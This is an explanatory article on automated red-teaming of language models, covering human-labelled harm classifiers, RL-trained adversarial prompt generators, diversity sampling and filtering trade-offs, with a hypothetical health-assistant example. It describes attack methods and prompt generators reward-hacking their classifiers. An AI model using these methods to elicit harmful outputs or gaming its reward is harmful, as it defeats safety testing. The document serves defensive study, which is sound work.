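# Red-teaming pipelines that combine human labels, harm classifiers and automated adversarial prompts

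## What the pipeline is for and the parts it is made of

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail, before others find them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives, which is called the prompt. The text it produces is called the output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Most outputs are harmless, but a model may also insult people, invent facts, help with a crime or give dangerous medical advice. Developers want to know which prompts cause these failures while they can still change the model or add safeguards.

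In one family of red-teaming methods, people label a varied sample of the target model's outputs, and a classifier learns from those labels to recognise harm. A second language model then learns to write prompts that elicit replies the classifier marks as harmful.

The term "red team" comes from military war-gaming, where such a team attacked its own side's plans by "thinking like the enemy" (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", but everyday use is looser. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a kind of exercise in which testers are told what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, trying different strategies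 to bring that behaviour out.

Red-teaming is now routine enough to have manuals. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software-security organisation OWASP, sets out eight phases from planning to repair. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment but warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Finding no vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how the team searched.

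A person who red-teams by hand writes prompts and reads the outputs to decide which are failures. For many kinds of harm, reading an output takes a few seconds, but a team that wants to try a hundred thousand prompts does not have time to read all the outputs. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses attacker models to write prompts, target models to answer them, and several judge models to rate the answers together.

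The target model is the language model under test. An adversarial prompt is an input that a person or program has written or selected to make the target model produce harmful output. The pipeline needs both a search for these prompts and a way to recognise harmful output. Without the search, even a team that recognises harm well can only sort the outputs of ordinary prompts, which may include few of the failures a determined user would reach. If the team recognises harm poorly, it cannot reliably tell which prompts work, however good the search is.

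The search for failures is already heavily automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and counted 190 automated and 38 manual, although people still write the instructions that steer the automated ones. A team can choose between two kinds of tool to recognise failures. A harm classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an output is to be harmful. A judge model is a general language model that decides whether an output is harmful using written criteria. Both depend on someone first deciding what "harmful" means, through the labelled examples for a classifier and the written criteria for a judge.

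### Starting with only a vague idea of the harm

Fully automated red-teaming relies on an existing harm classifier instead of having people label the target model's outputs during the exercise. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022 with a classifier for offensive text. This suits harms that other people have already defined and collected examples of.

Many teams know that their product should not mislead or endanger its users, but could not say which of two borderline replies is unacceptable. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) compare red-teaming with a precise definition of harm to finding a needle in a haystack. In the realistic case, they write, the haystack holds many kinds of needles, and the team has only a vague description of the one it wants.

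Some of the vagueness arises because a model with new abilities may do kinds of harm that nobody has catalogued. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can only measure "preexisting notions of harm", as Microsoft's AI red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). When models became more persuasive than earlier chatbots, for example, the team had to work out how somebody might misuse that ability before it could test for the misuse.

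The people who commission the search supply the rest, including any criteria for harm. Feffer and colleagues found some red-teaming instructions that list categories of harm with criteria for each, and others that never define a harmful response. In a large 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues explicitly asked people to make the AI behave badly. Human testers can use common sense to follow such an instruction, but a classifier needs examples of both harmful and harmless responses.

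Casper and colleagues propose looking at the target model's outputs before settling on a definition of harm. They cite research finding that people form preferences gradually and that those preferences depend heavily on context, and they infer that a team may need to interact with a model before it can tell which behaviour it objects to. They acknowledge that the less a red team knows at the start, the more work it must put into exploration and screening data by hand. A team with a well-defined harm and a classifier that already works on its own model's outputs has much less reason to do this work.

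### Explore, Establish, Exploit

The paper is named after the pipeline's three steps. In the first, Explore, the team collects a large number of outputs from the target model without attacking it. The share of these outputs that are harmful is the base rate. People cannot read the whole collection, so the team has to pick a subset, and a purely random one would consist mostly of whatever the model produces most often.

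Casper and colleagues use diversity sampling, which means choosing a subset of outputs that covers different kinds, not only the common ones. To find the kinds, they turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters, and the team draws outputs from every cluster.

The Establish step starts with people reading the subset and labelling each output. The red team chooses the labels, one of which must represent the unwanted behaviour. The labelled outputs become training examples for a harm classifier, which can then score any number of new outputs without anyone reading them.

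Precision and recall measure how well a classifier identifies harmful outputs. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that are flagged. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. One that flags every output has perfect recall, but if only one output in a hundred is harmful, its precision is 1%.

Reading the model's outputs also lets the team revise its idea of the failure. When Casper and colleagues looked for false statements, they found that many of the model's sentences were opinions, or were too vague or obscure to judge true or false by common knowledge, so they added a "neither" label. An existing true-or-false dataset would not have had that label.

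The last step, Exploit, is the attack itself. It uses a prompt generator, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write adversarial prompts. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a score, called the reward, and small adjustments to the model make high-scoring outputs more likely. In each round, the prompt generator writes a batch of prompts, the target model replies, the harm classifier scores the replies, and the training procedure adjusts the prompt generator accordingly. The method needs only the target model's replies, not access to its inner workings, so it also works on a model that the red team can reach only over a network. After training, producing new adversarial prompts takes little compute. The general approach is still used on the largest systems. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that OpenAI uses reinforcement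 learning to train a red-teaming model for its production models.

If the reward depends only on harm, the prompt generator can earn the same reward again by repeating a prompt that scores well. Its output may then narrow to a few near-identical prompts, a problem called mode collapse, which leaves the red team with one discovery instead of many. Casper and colleagues therefore add a second term to the reward, which is larger when the prompts in a batch differ from one another. They again measure difference with embeddings, this time of the prompts.

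Teams usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced harmful output. The rate therefore depends on the evaluator's accuracy. When the evaluator is the same classifier that supplied the reward for training the prompt generator, a high rate may mean that the generator has found real failures, or that it has found prompts whose harmless outputs the classifier labels as harmful.

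At the end the team has more than a list of prompts. Casper and colleagues count three products, and they give each a use of its own:

- The labelled dataset of varied outputs can help researchers study how the model's internal workings relate to its behaviour.
- The harm classifier can filter the model's outputs, or the text on which developers train a later model.
- The prompt generator is a source of adversarial prompts for further probing, and for adversarial training, in which developers train the target model to respond well to the attacks.

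Because the classifier and the dataset have uses apart from the attack, a disappointing Exploit step need not make the whole exercise a waste.

### Likeness to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of this sequence is also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique for making chatbots behave as people want. In that technique, people judge samples of a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model until its outputs score well. Casper and colleagues describe their approach as a form of this technique with an unusually involved and open-ended feedback step. The harm classifier takes the place of the reward model and gives high scores to the kinds of output that people labelled as bad.

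Red-teaming also differs from ordinary training from human feedback in which model it changes. The target model gives a reply *T*(*p*) to a prompt *p*, and the classifier gives that reply a harm score *h*(*T*(*p*)). Ordinary training adjusts *T* so that its replies please people more. Red-teaming leaves *T* unchanged and adjusts the source of the prompts to raise the average of *h*(*T*(*p*)). This part of the reward depends only on the reply, so a polite prompt gets a high reward if the answer is dangerous, and an offensive one gets none if the answer is harmless.

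The two techniques also share a weakness. Both take their reward from a model that approximates human judgement, and training raises that model's score whether or not human judges would agree with it. Suppose a classifier for harmful medical advice gives a high score to any reply that names a drug. A prompt generator could then earn its reward by asking ordinary questions about drugs, even if all the answers were harmless. Raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. In a red-teaming pipeline, it produces a long list of harmless replies wrongly recorded as failures.

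### A hypothetical health assistant

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers health questions from the public, and wants to red-team it before release. The company samples 80,000 of the assistant's replies to ordinary questions. Of these, 800 (1%) are unsafe, but the company does not know how many there are or which ones. It can pay for 4,000 human labels, enough to have one person read one in every twenty replies. These proportions are close to those in the first experiment by Casper and colleagues, who sampled 80,000 sentences from a small language model, fewer than 1% of them toxic.

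The company's idea of the harm is vague in the way described above. The company could start from the working definition in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), a study in which physicians graded chatbots' answers. The study classed an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient when the patient or a caregiver acted on it. One of its examples is advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby.

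An answer about childhood fever could be accurate but fail to mention that a fever above 38°C in a baby under three months old needs emergency care. The physicians had a separate heading for missing information. The company would have to decide whether such an answer is unsafe, and it may not realize this until somebody reads one.

The 1% is an assumption and might well be too low for a real assistant. Draelos and colleagues found that 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, though they tested chatbots from late 2024 and only one physician graded each question. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a judge model to score 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and rated about one in five high-risk. Each conversation was scored by its worst reply, so the share of individual replies that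 were high-risk would be lower.

The high-risk share also depends on the threshold. On a scale from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, the researchers counted scores of 3 or lower as high-risk. If they had counted only conversations that scored 1, the share would have been 4% to 6%. When the judge model was also given what each user had revealed about their health in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, although the replies were the same. A base rate of 1% fits an assistant that is much safer than these chatbots, or a company that defines "unsafe" narrowly.

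## Fully automated red-teaming and what it takes for granted

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay because hostile users had provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages on Twitter. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for that attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as a cautionary example. Developers at the time relied on people to write test questions by hand, which was expensive and limited how many failures they could find. The DeepMind researchers had a language model write the questions instead.

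Their target model was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A hand-written introduction before every conversation told Gopher to act as a polite and respectful assistant. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a harm classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The researchers counted an answer as offensive if that probability was at least 50%.

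### Four ways of writing the questions

The simplest method was zero-shot generation, in which the model sees no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued it. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions, mostly small talk about work, family and hobbies. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Since few of the questions were hostile, this is probably close to the chatbot's base rate of offensive answers in casual conversation.

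The other three methods used those results to write more effective questions. In few-shot generation, the researchers put five of the earlier questions into the list as examples for Gopher to imitate. They picked each question with a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the classifier's score for the answer to that question. They were therefore about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question whose answer scored 0.9 as one whose answer scored 0.1.

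In the supervised learning method, the researchers trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive answers, so that it would write more questions like them. They went through the set only once, to keep the model from overfitting and producing less varied questions.

Reinforcement learning started from that supervised model. The reward for a question was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's score. The reward is about 0.7 when the score is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. The prompt generator could therefore keep increasing its reward by making the classifier more certain, even after an answer already counted as offensive. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

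To prevent mode collapse, the researchers added a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compared the generator's probabilities for each next word, or piece of a word, with those of the supervised model it had started from. Training minimised

α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

where the second term falls as the generator learns to earn more reward. A smaller α lets the generator move further from ordinary questions. The researchers tried 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

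The results below include human-written questions for comparison. Self-BLEU measures how much a question's wording overlaps with other questions from the same method, so higher scores mean more repetition.

| Source of questions | Offensive answers | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
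| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which often drew offensive answers. The 42.3% therefore measures how well one idea worked and gives little information about how many different failures the chatbot had. Newer models narrow in the same way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs in which attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their original diversity while their success rate rose.

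When Perez and colleagues used a Gopher model with only 7 billion parameters and made few-shot selection favour successful questions more heavily, 13.4% of the chatbot's answers were offensive. Surprisingly, this roughly matched reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty, without any training of the generator and with much less repetitive questions (a Self-BLEU of 33.7). However, 36% of the questions were offensive themselves.

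### The people behind the classifier

The labels used to train the harm classifier came from an earlier project at Facebook, not from people labelling Gopher's answers. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes the project, in which paid crowdworkers chatted with bots and tried to goad them into unsafe replies. Most of the bots were versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's own chatbot, and some were DialoGPT, from another developer. The project produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

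The worker who had prompted a reply estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or half or more. At least three other workers then marked the reply as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or some other offence. Xu and colleagues counted a reply as offensive if the first worker had chosen "half or more", or if at least half of all the workers had called it unsafe. The workers agreed moderately on whether replies were safe or offensive, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All of them were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers warn that deciding by consensus may miss offence to underrepresented groups.

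DeepMind's team made its classifier by training a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on this dataset. The team had also tried ready-made classifiers such as Google's Perspective API, but those that ignored the earlier conversation were inaccurate. The "fully automated" exercise therefore depended on a large, recent labelling effort that happened to cover chatbot conversations.

The classifier also learned from its dataset to treat a message's position as a clue to whether it was offensive. The human always spoke first in those conversations, so people had written all the odd-numbered messages, which were offensive 3.5 times as often as the bots' replies. When Perez and colleagues used the classifier to score the generated questions, which also came first, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as answers. They put "Hello" before each question, which moved it to second place, and the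 number of flagged questions fell by the same factor. This error affected the scores for questions rather than answers, so it did not distort the reward. But the team found it only because the number looked odd, and a less obvious bias in the scores for answers could have distorted the reward without being noticed.

The team acknowledges this danger. They write that if a classifier flags many harmless answers, a red team should use it only to find candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. They consider missed harm worse than false alarms, because whole kinds of failure can go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also raises more false alarms. All the percentages of offensive answers in the table come from the classifier, and some of its most confident decisions are debatable, such as its decision on a reply that the world would be better if somebody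 had killed Hitler as a baby.

Lowering the threshold cannot help with harm that the labels never covered. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. For the health assistant, a classifier trained on the Facebook data would flag an insult, but nothing in its training would lead it to flag a polite answer that failed to advise taking a feverish newborn to hospital.

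For some harms the team needed no labels, because a simple rule could identify them. To find leaks of training data, they searched the answers for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the training text, and found 1,709 cases among the 500,000 answers. To find leaked contact details, they generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers and searched the replies for anything formatted like a phone number. They found 3,206 replies with phone numbers, some of them real helplines that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. The rule could detect phone numbers, but it couldn't be used to judge whether the chatbot had a good reason to give them.

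### How good were the human-written questions?

The 2,598 human-written questions came from the same Facebook dataset. Questions from reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty slightly outperformed them and were nearly as varied. This suggests that a model can replace paid adversaries, but the comparison is unfair to the people, who wrote their questions for other chatbots and had 14-message conversations to work with. Xu and colleagues found that workers drew out more unsafe replies as a conversation went on, perhaps because they were learning that bot's weaknesses. The comparison leaves out most of that skill because it puts only their questions to an unfamiliar chatbot.

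It is also unclear which questions these were. Perez and colleagues say that the dataset contains 2,598 questions that open a conversation. Xu and colleagues give the same number for all the messages in the dataset's test set, including those written by bots. This may be a coincidence, but if it is not, the human set included more than opening questions, and the 11.7% is harder to interpret.

The two approaches found partly different failures. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive answers from Gopher, 37 never appeared in the Facebook dataset. The human questions were also offensive far more often, so the red-teaming model was better at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive answers.

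### Replications and later use

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with small public models. GPT-2, with about 770 million parameters, wrote questions for BlenderBot, and a classifier trained on the Facebook data scored the replies. Zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 1.7% of the time and few-shot questions 14.7%. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 4.2% when the starting model had learned from successful zero-shot questions and 68.9% when it had learned from successful few-shot ones, so the starting examples mattered more than the reinforcement learning. The generator's questions again lacked variety, with 83% containing the same sexual word. The workers in the Facebook project had labelled BlenderBot's replies, so the classifier probably suited this target better than it had Gopher.

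*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing automated attacks, includes the zero-shot and few-shot methods among its 18 but neither of the two that train a generator. It also tested its own classifier against human labels. Other researchers have kept the reinforcement-learning loop and tried to make its prompts more varied. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes the loop with a fixed toxicity classifier as its baseline, and warns that simply maximising the reward makes the generator exploit a few kinds of prompt. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) scores replies with Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta.

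### The two designs step by step

Both designs depend on human labels but differ in when people label, whose outputs they read and who chooses the categories. The right-hand column below follows Casper and colleagues' search for false statements.

| Step | Fully automated design (Gopher) | Design with new human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the target model's outputs | The team skips this step | The team samples outputs and selects a varied subset |
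| Label outputs | Crowdworkers labelled other chatbots' replies before the exercise | Contractors label the target model's own statements during the exercise |
| Choose categories | The team inherits "safe" and "offensive" | The team reads outputs and settles on "true", "false" and "neither" |
| Train the harm classifier | The team uses the existing dataset | The team uses the new labels |
| Write prompts | Four methods, one of them reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
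| Limit repetition | A KL penalty | A reward for prompts that differ from one another |

The left-hand design takes much less work for anyone who already has a suitable dataset, but an existing dataset may not suit the task. When Casper and colleagues used a ready-made set of true and false claims instead of their own labels, the generator learned to score well without eliciting false statements.

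### Would a filter do the same job?

A more basic objection from Casper and colleagues is that searching for prompts that cause a failure would add little if a team can already recognise that failure automatically. The team could instead block every output that its classifier flags, or remove similar text from the training data. Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier red-teaming research and found that it rarely considered this simple alternative.

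The Facebook project tested filtering directly. Xu and colleagues attached a classifier to BlenderBot and had the bot change the subject whenever the classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's reply. They then collected replies to 180 hostile conversations and had people judge them. The share of unsafe replies was 45% without a filter and 5.6% (about ten replies) with the best one.

Those conversations were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt to the filter. Workers could adapt during the original data collection, when three filtered versions of BlenderBot gave offensive replies 10%, 11% and 22% of the time, compared with 29% for the unfiltered bot. The filters used earlier classifiers that had not been trained on the new data, and Xu and colleagues caution against ranking the bots by these figures because the workers' skill varied. Still, a determined user could evidently get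 past the filters quite often.

Removing offensive text from the training data appears to be less effective. DialoGPT's developers excluded offensive forums, but when Xu and colleagues gave the model comments from a dataset of toxic Wikipedia discussions, at most 68% of its replies were safe. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on clean text never learns how to respond to abuse and may copy it.

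An automated red team that uses the same classifier as the filter will miss the same harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 offensive answers and the classifier recognises 900. The filter blocks those 900 and the red team reports the same 900, so neither catches the other 100. To find them, the red team needs a better way of recognising harm than the filter has, such as a larger classifier or people who read the answers.

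A red-teaming pipeline could also run the same classifier at a lower threshold. A product cannot easily do this, because every false alarm spoils a harmless conversation. In red-teaming, someone just spends a few seconds reading the false alarm. This only works if people read what the classifier flags, so the exercise is no longer fully automated.

A better reply to the objection is that red-teaming can show why a model fails. When the chatbot kept telling an offensive joke about dyslexic people, Perez and colleagues found that the joke appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data. A filter would have blocked the joke each time without revealing where it came from. The team also grouped the questions that drew offensive answers and found that the chatbot tended to accept unethical premises. They suggested adding examples to its introduction in which a speaker rejects such a premise. In longer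 generated conversations, one offensive reply made later ones more likely, which is a reason to end offensive conversations early.

Some harms are also hard to see in a single output. The team compared how the chatbot talked about different groups and found that it was offensive about white men more often than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. They attributed this to the wording of the chatbot's introduction. A filter that checks one reply at a time could remove the worst replies but could not detect the unequal treatment.

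Even when a filter is the right fix, a team may need to search for failures before it knows which filter to build. After finding the leaked phone numbers, Perez and colleagues recommended blocking numbers that are rare in the training data. The same kind of search for home addresses found only one, apparently invented, so an address filter would have been mostly wasted effort.

Filters also have practical drawbacks. Xu and colleagues note that a separate classifier needs extra computing power, and that anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can remove the classifier. A developer who plans such a release therefore has good reason to fix the model itself, and prompts that make the model fail help with that.

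The objection also applies to part of the pipeline that Casper and colleagues propose. Once they have trained a classifier on their new labels, they could use it as a filter and skip the attack. They present their method as competitive with filtering because no suitable classifier exists at the start, but this supports only the first two steps, Explore and Establish. The third step, Exploit, is useful for the same reasons as attacking Gopher, because the prompts may reveal causes and developers can use them to train a more robust model.

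## Sampling the target model's outputs so that people see its range

A random sample of a model's outputs contains harmful ones only as often as the model produces them. If 1% of the health assistant's replies are unsafe, the company's 4,000 labels will cover about 40 unsafe replies and 3,960 safe ones. A classifier needs safe examples too, but once it has been trained on many safe replies about hay fever, another one barely improves it.

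Many harms are much rarer than 1%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a content filter for OpenAI's products, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. If each output has a probability *p* of showing some harm, a random sample of *n* outputs misses that harm with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.017% and *n* = 4,000, this is 51%, so a team that labels all 4,000 outputs has about an even chance of seeing no example. Even if all 4,000 replies were safe, the company could be 95% confident only that the unsafe share was below about 0.075%, which allows up to about 60 unsafe replies among 80,000.

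### How the clustering works

Casper and colleagues first attacked GPT-2-xl, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated whole paragraphs without a prompt and split these into sentences. Generating one sentence at a time would have produced only the opening sentences of texts.

Next they needed an embedding for each sentence. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. As the embedding, the researchers used the last layer's activations at the sentence's last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. They used the target model's own activations because other research had suggested that these may hold something like intentions, which the wording alone might not reveal.

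The team then chose a number of clusters, *k*, and used k-means clustering to group the embeddings. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The team then drew the same number of sentences from every cluster, so a cluster of 200 would contribute as many as a cluster of 5,000.

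If *k*, the number of clusters, is too small, the algorithm groups rare kinds of output with common ones, where they are hard to find. Setting it too high splits common topics into near-duplicate clusters, so most of the labels again go to whatever the model produces most.

### Getting factual claims out of GPT-3

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, so Casper and colleagues could not read its activations and instead used embeddings from a separate text encoder. Another difficulty was that most sentences are not factual claims and so cannot be false.

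They therefore gave GPT-3 eight short prompts asking for a random, weird or counterintuitive fact. They trained a classifier to tell GPT-3's sentences from the claims in CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false statements, and discarded the 15% of sentences that least resembled claims. They also used simple rules to remove sentences that contained pronouns, numbers, dollar signs or the word "according", had fewer than four words, or did not begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop. Even so, 18% of the 20,000 statements sent to human labellers ended up labelled as neither true nor false.

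Each filter also limits what people can discover. The rule against numbers removes false dates and invented statistics, and the rule against pronouns removes many claims about people. The prompts shift the sample too, because a model may be wrong more often when asked for a counterintuitive fact. People labelled 22% of the statements false, but that figure doesn't measure how often GPT-3 makes false statements in ordinary use.

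The researchers tried only one method of diversity sampling, K-means, and did not compare it with a random sample. The argument for using K-means is based more on arithmetic than on a measured gain.

### Fifty clusters of medical advice

Suppose the health company sorts its 80,000 replies into 50 clusters. One cluster holds only 400 replies, all about fever in young babies, and half of those are unsafe because they leave out the emergency advice. The other 600 unsafe replies are evenly spread over the remaining 79,600, a rate of about 0.75%.

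A random sample of 4,000 replies takes about one in twenty from each cluster. It includes about 20 replies from the small cluster, 10 of them unsafe, and about 30 unsafe replies from the other 49 clusters. Drawing 80 replies from each of the 50 clusters requires the same amount of reading but finds 40 unsafe replies in the small cluster and again about 30 in the others, for a total of 70 instead of 40. The problem with babies is also easier to notice when it affects 40 of the 80 replies from one cluster than when it affects 10 scattered among 4,000.

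This gain depends on harm being concentrated in a small cluster. If all 800 unsafe replies were in one cluster of 8,000, a random sample would still find about 40, but equal draws would find only 8, because the cluster would get 80 labels. For its own data, OpenAI's team compromised by weighting groups by the square root of their size. The table applies all three rules to both cases, assuming that the other 49 clusters are equal in size.

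| How the company divides its 4,000 labels | Unsafe replies found if a small cluster is half unsafe | Unsafe replies found if all are in one large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to cluster size, as a random sample does | 40 | 40 |
| By the square root of cluster size | 50 | 18 |
| Equally | 70 | 8 |

The company does not know in advance which case it is in, which is a reason to use some of the labels on a random sample.

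Equal draws also distort the base rate. Seventy unsafe replies in 4,000 would suggest that 1.75% of the assistant's replies are unsafe, when the true share is 1%. To correct this, the company counts each labelled reply as many times as the number of replies it represents. A labelled reply from the small cluster represents 400/80 = 5 replies, and one from any other cluster represents about 1,624/80, or roughly 20. The estimate is then 40 × 5 + 30 × 20 = 800 unsafe replies, or 1% of 80,000. In general,

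estimated base rate = Σ (*N*ᵢ/*N*) × (*u*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of replies in cluster *i*, *N* is the number in all clusters, and *u*ᵢ is the number of unsafe replies among the *n*ᵢ that people labelled. The company can only do this if it has recorded the size of every cluster and which cluster each labelled reply came from.

In this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample. Very unequal clusters would make it less precise. If one cluster held 20,000 replies, each of its 80 labels would represent 250 replies, and a single unsafe reply among those 80 would move the estimate by 0.3 percentage points.

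### Topic lists and uncertain classifiers

Clustering derives the groups from the outputs, but a team can instead define them beforehand. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this in a method called HARM. Its taxonomy has eight broad risk categories, which divide into 71 axes, then 274 buckets and finally 2,255 descriptors. GPT-3.5 wrote about 128,000 test questions from the taxonomy, an average of about 57 per descriptor. The procedure kept adjusting which descriptors it drew so that the questions stayed evenly spread.

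Every target model gets the same opening questions, so a team can compare models topic by topic. The researchers put 24,250 of the questions to six open models and had GPT-3.5 rate the safety of the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 96 out of 100 on crime but 78 on professional advice, which includes medicine. A health company that looked only at the model's overall score of 87 would have missed the weakness that matters most to it.

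GPT-4 drafted most of this taxonomy by analogy with an existing taxonomy of social bias, which made it broad, but topics that neither GPT-4 nor the researchers thought of get no questions. Spreading questions evenly across the 2,255 descriptors also does not measure the base rate, because users do not ask about all of them equally often.

Once a team has even a rough classifier, it can use the scores to choose what people label next. Markov and colleagues ran three sampling methods in parallel on OpenAI's user data: picking samples at random, picking from those that scored above a threshold, and picking those that scored closest to 0.5. The last method, called uncertainty sampling, is meant to get labels where the classifier is least certain and most needs them. Selecting by score turned up as much as 22 times more undesired content than random sampling, and the resulting classifier performed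 up to ten times better on rare categories.

Uncertainty sampling can't be the first step because it requires a classifier. OpenAI's team started with artificial examples written by GPT-3, which show labellers what self-harm content might look like but not what a particular target model produces. Even once a classifier exists, uncertainty sampling skips any output that the classifier confidently scores as safe. If the health company's first classifier has learned to detect wrong doses, a fluent reply that omits emergency advice may score 0.02 and never be read by a person. The random selection can include such replies, and it also keeps part of the data representative of real use.

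### Ranking real conversations for review

A company whose product is already in use can sample real user requests, but there are far too many conversations for people to read, so the company needs a way to rank them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has done this since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment includes whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, a priority score for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

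At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages are measured against the classifier's labels, so harm that both models miss does not lower them.

The amount of reading this saves depends on the base rate. If 1% of 80,000 conversations were harmful, the same rates would flag 624 of the 800 harmful ones and 792 harmless ones, so nearly half of the flagged conversations would be harmful. At the 0.04% base rate that OpenAI found for self-harm, about 25 of 825 flagged conversations would be harmful, and reviewers would depend on the priority score to decide what to read first.

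A news report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that the system groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. It also says that Anthropic tested whether the method generalises by removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, and that the share of such conversations Claude caught hardly fell. This suggests the method could catch harms nobody has labelled, although both of these harms are well known and covered elsewhere in the text a language model is trained on.

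Anthropic designed the method to catch misuse, but the health assistant's worst failures involve innocent requests, such as a parent asking about a baby's fever. The company could have its model assess the advice instead, but if the model lacked the information that a feverish newborn needs emergency care when it wrote the reply, it would probably miss the error when assessing it.

Another way to rank conversations is by users' reactions. OpenAI had reasoning models find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports that these conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and that the reasoning models needed no list of failures. One user had asked for a spreadsheet macro and came back to report that it had deleted all their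 data, a fault that would have been hard to detect without the complaint. This method can miss falsely reassuring medical advice, which leaves people content at least until after the conversation ends.

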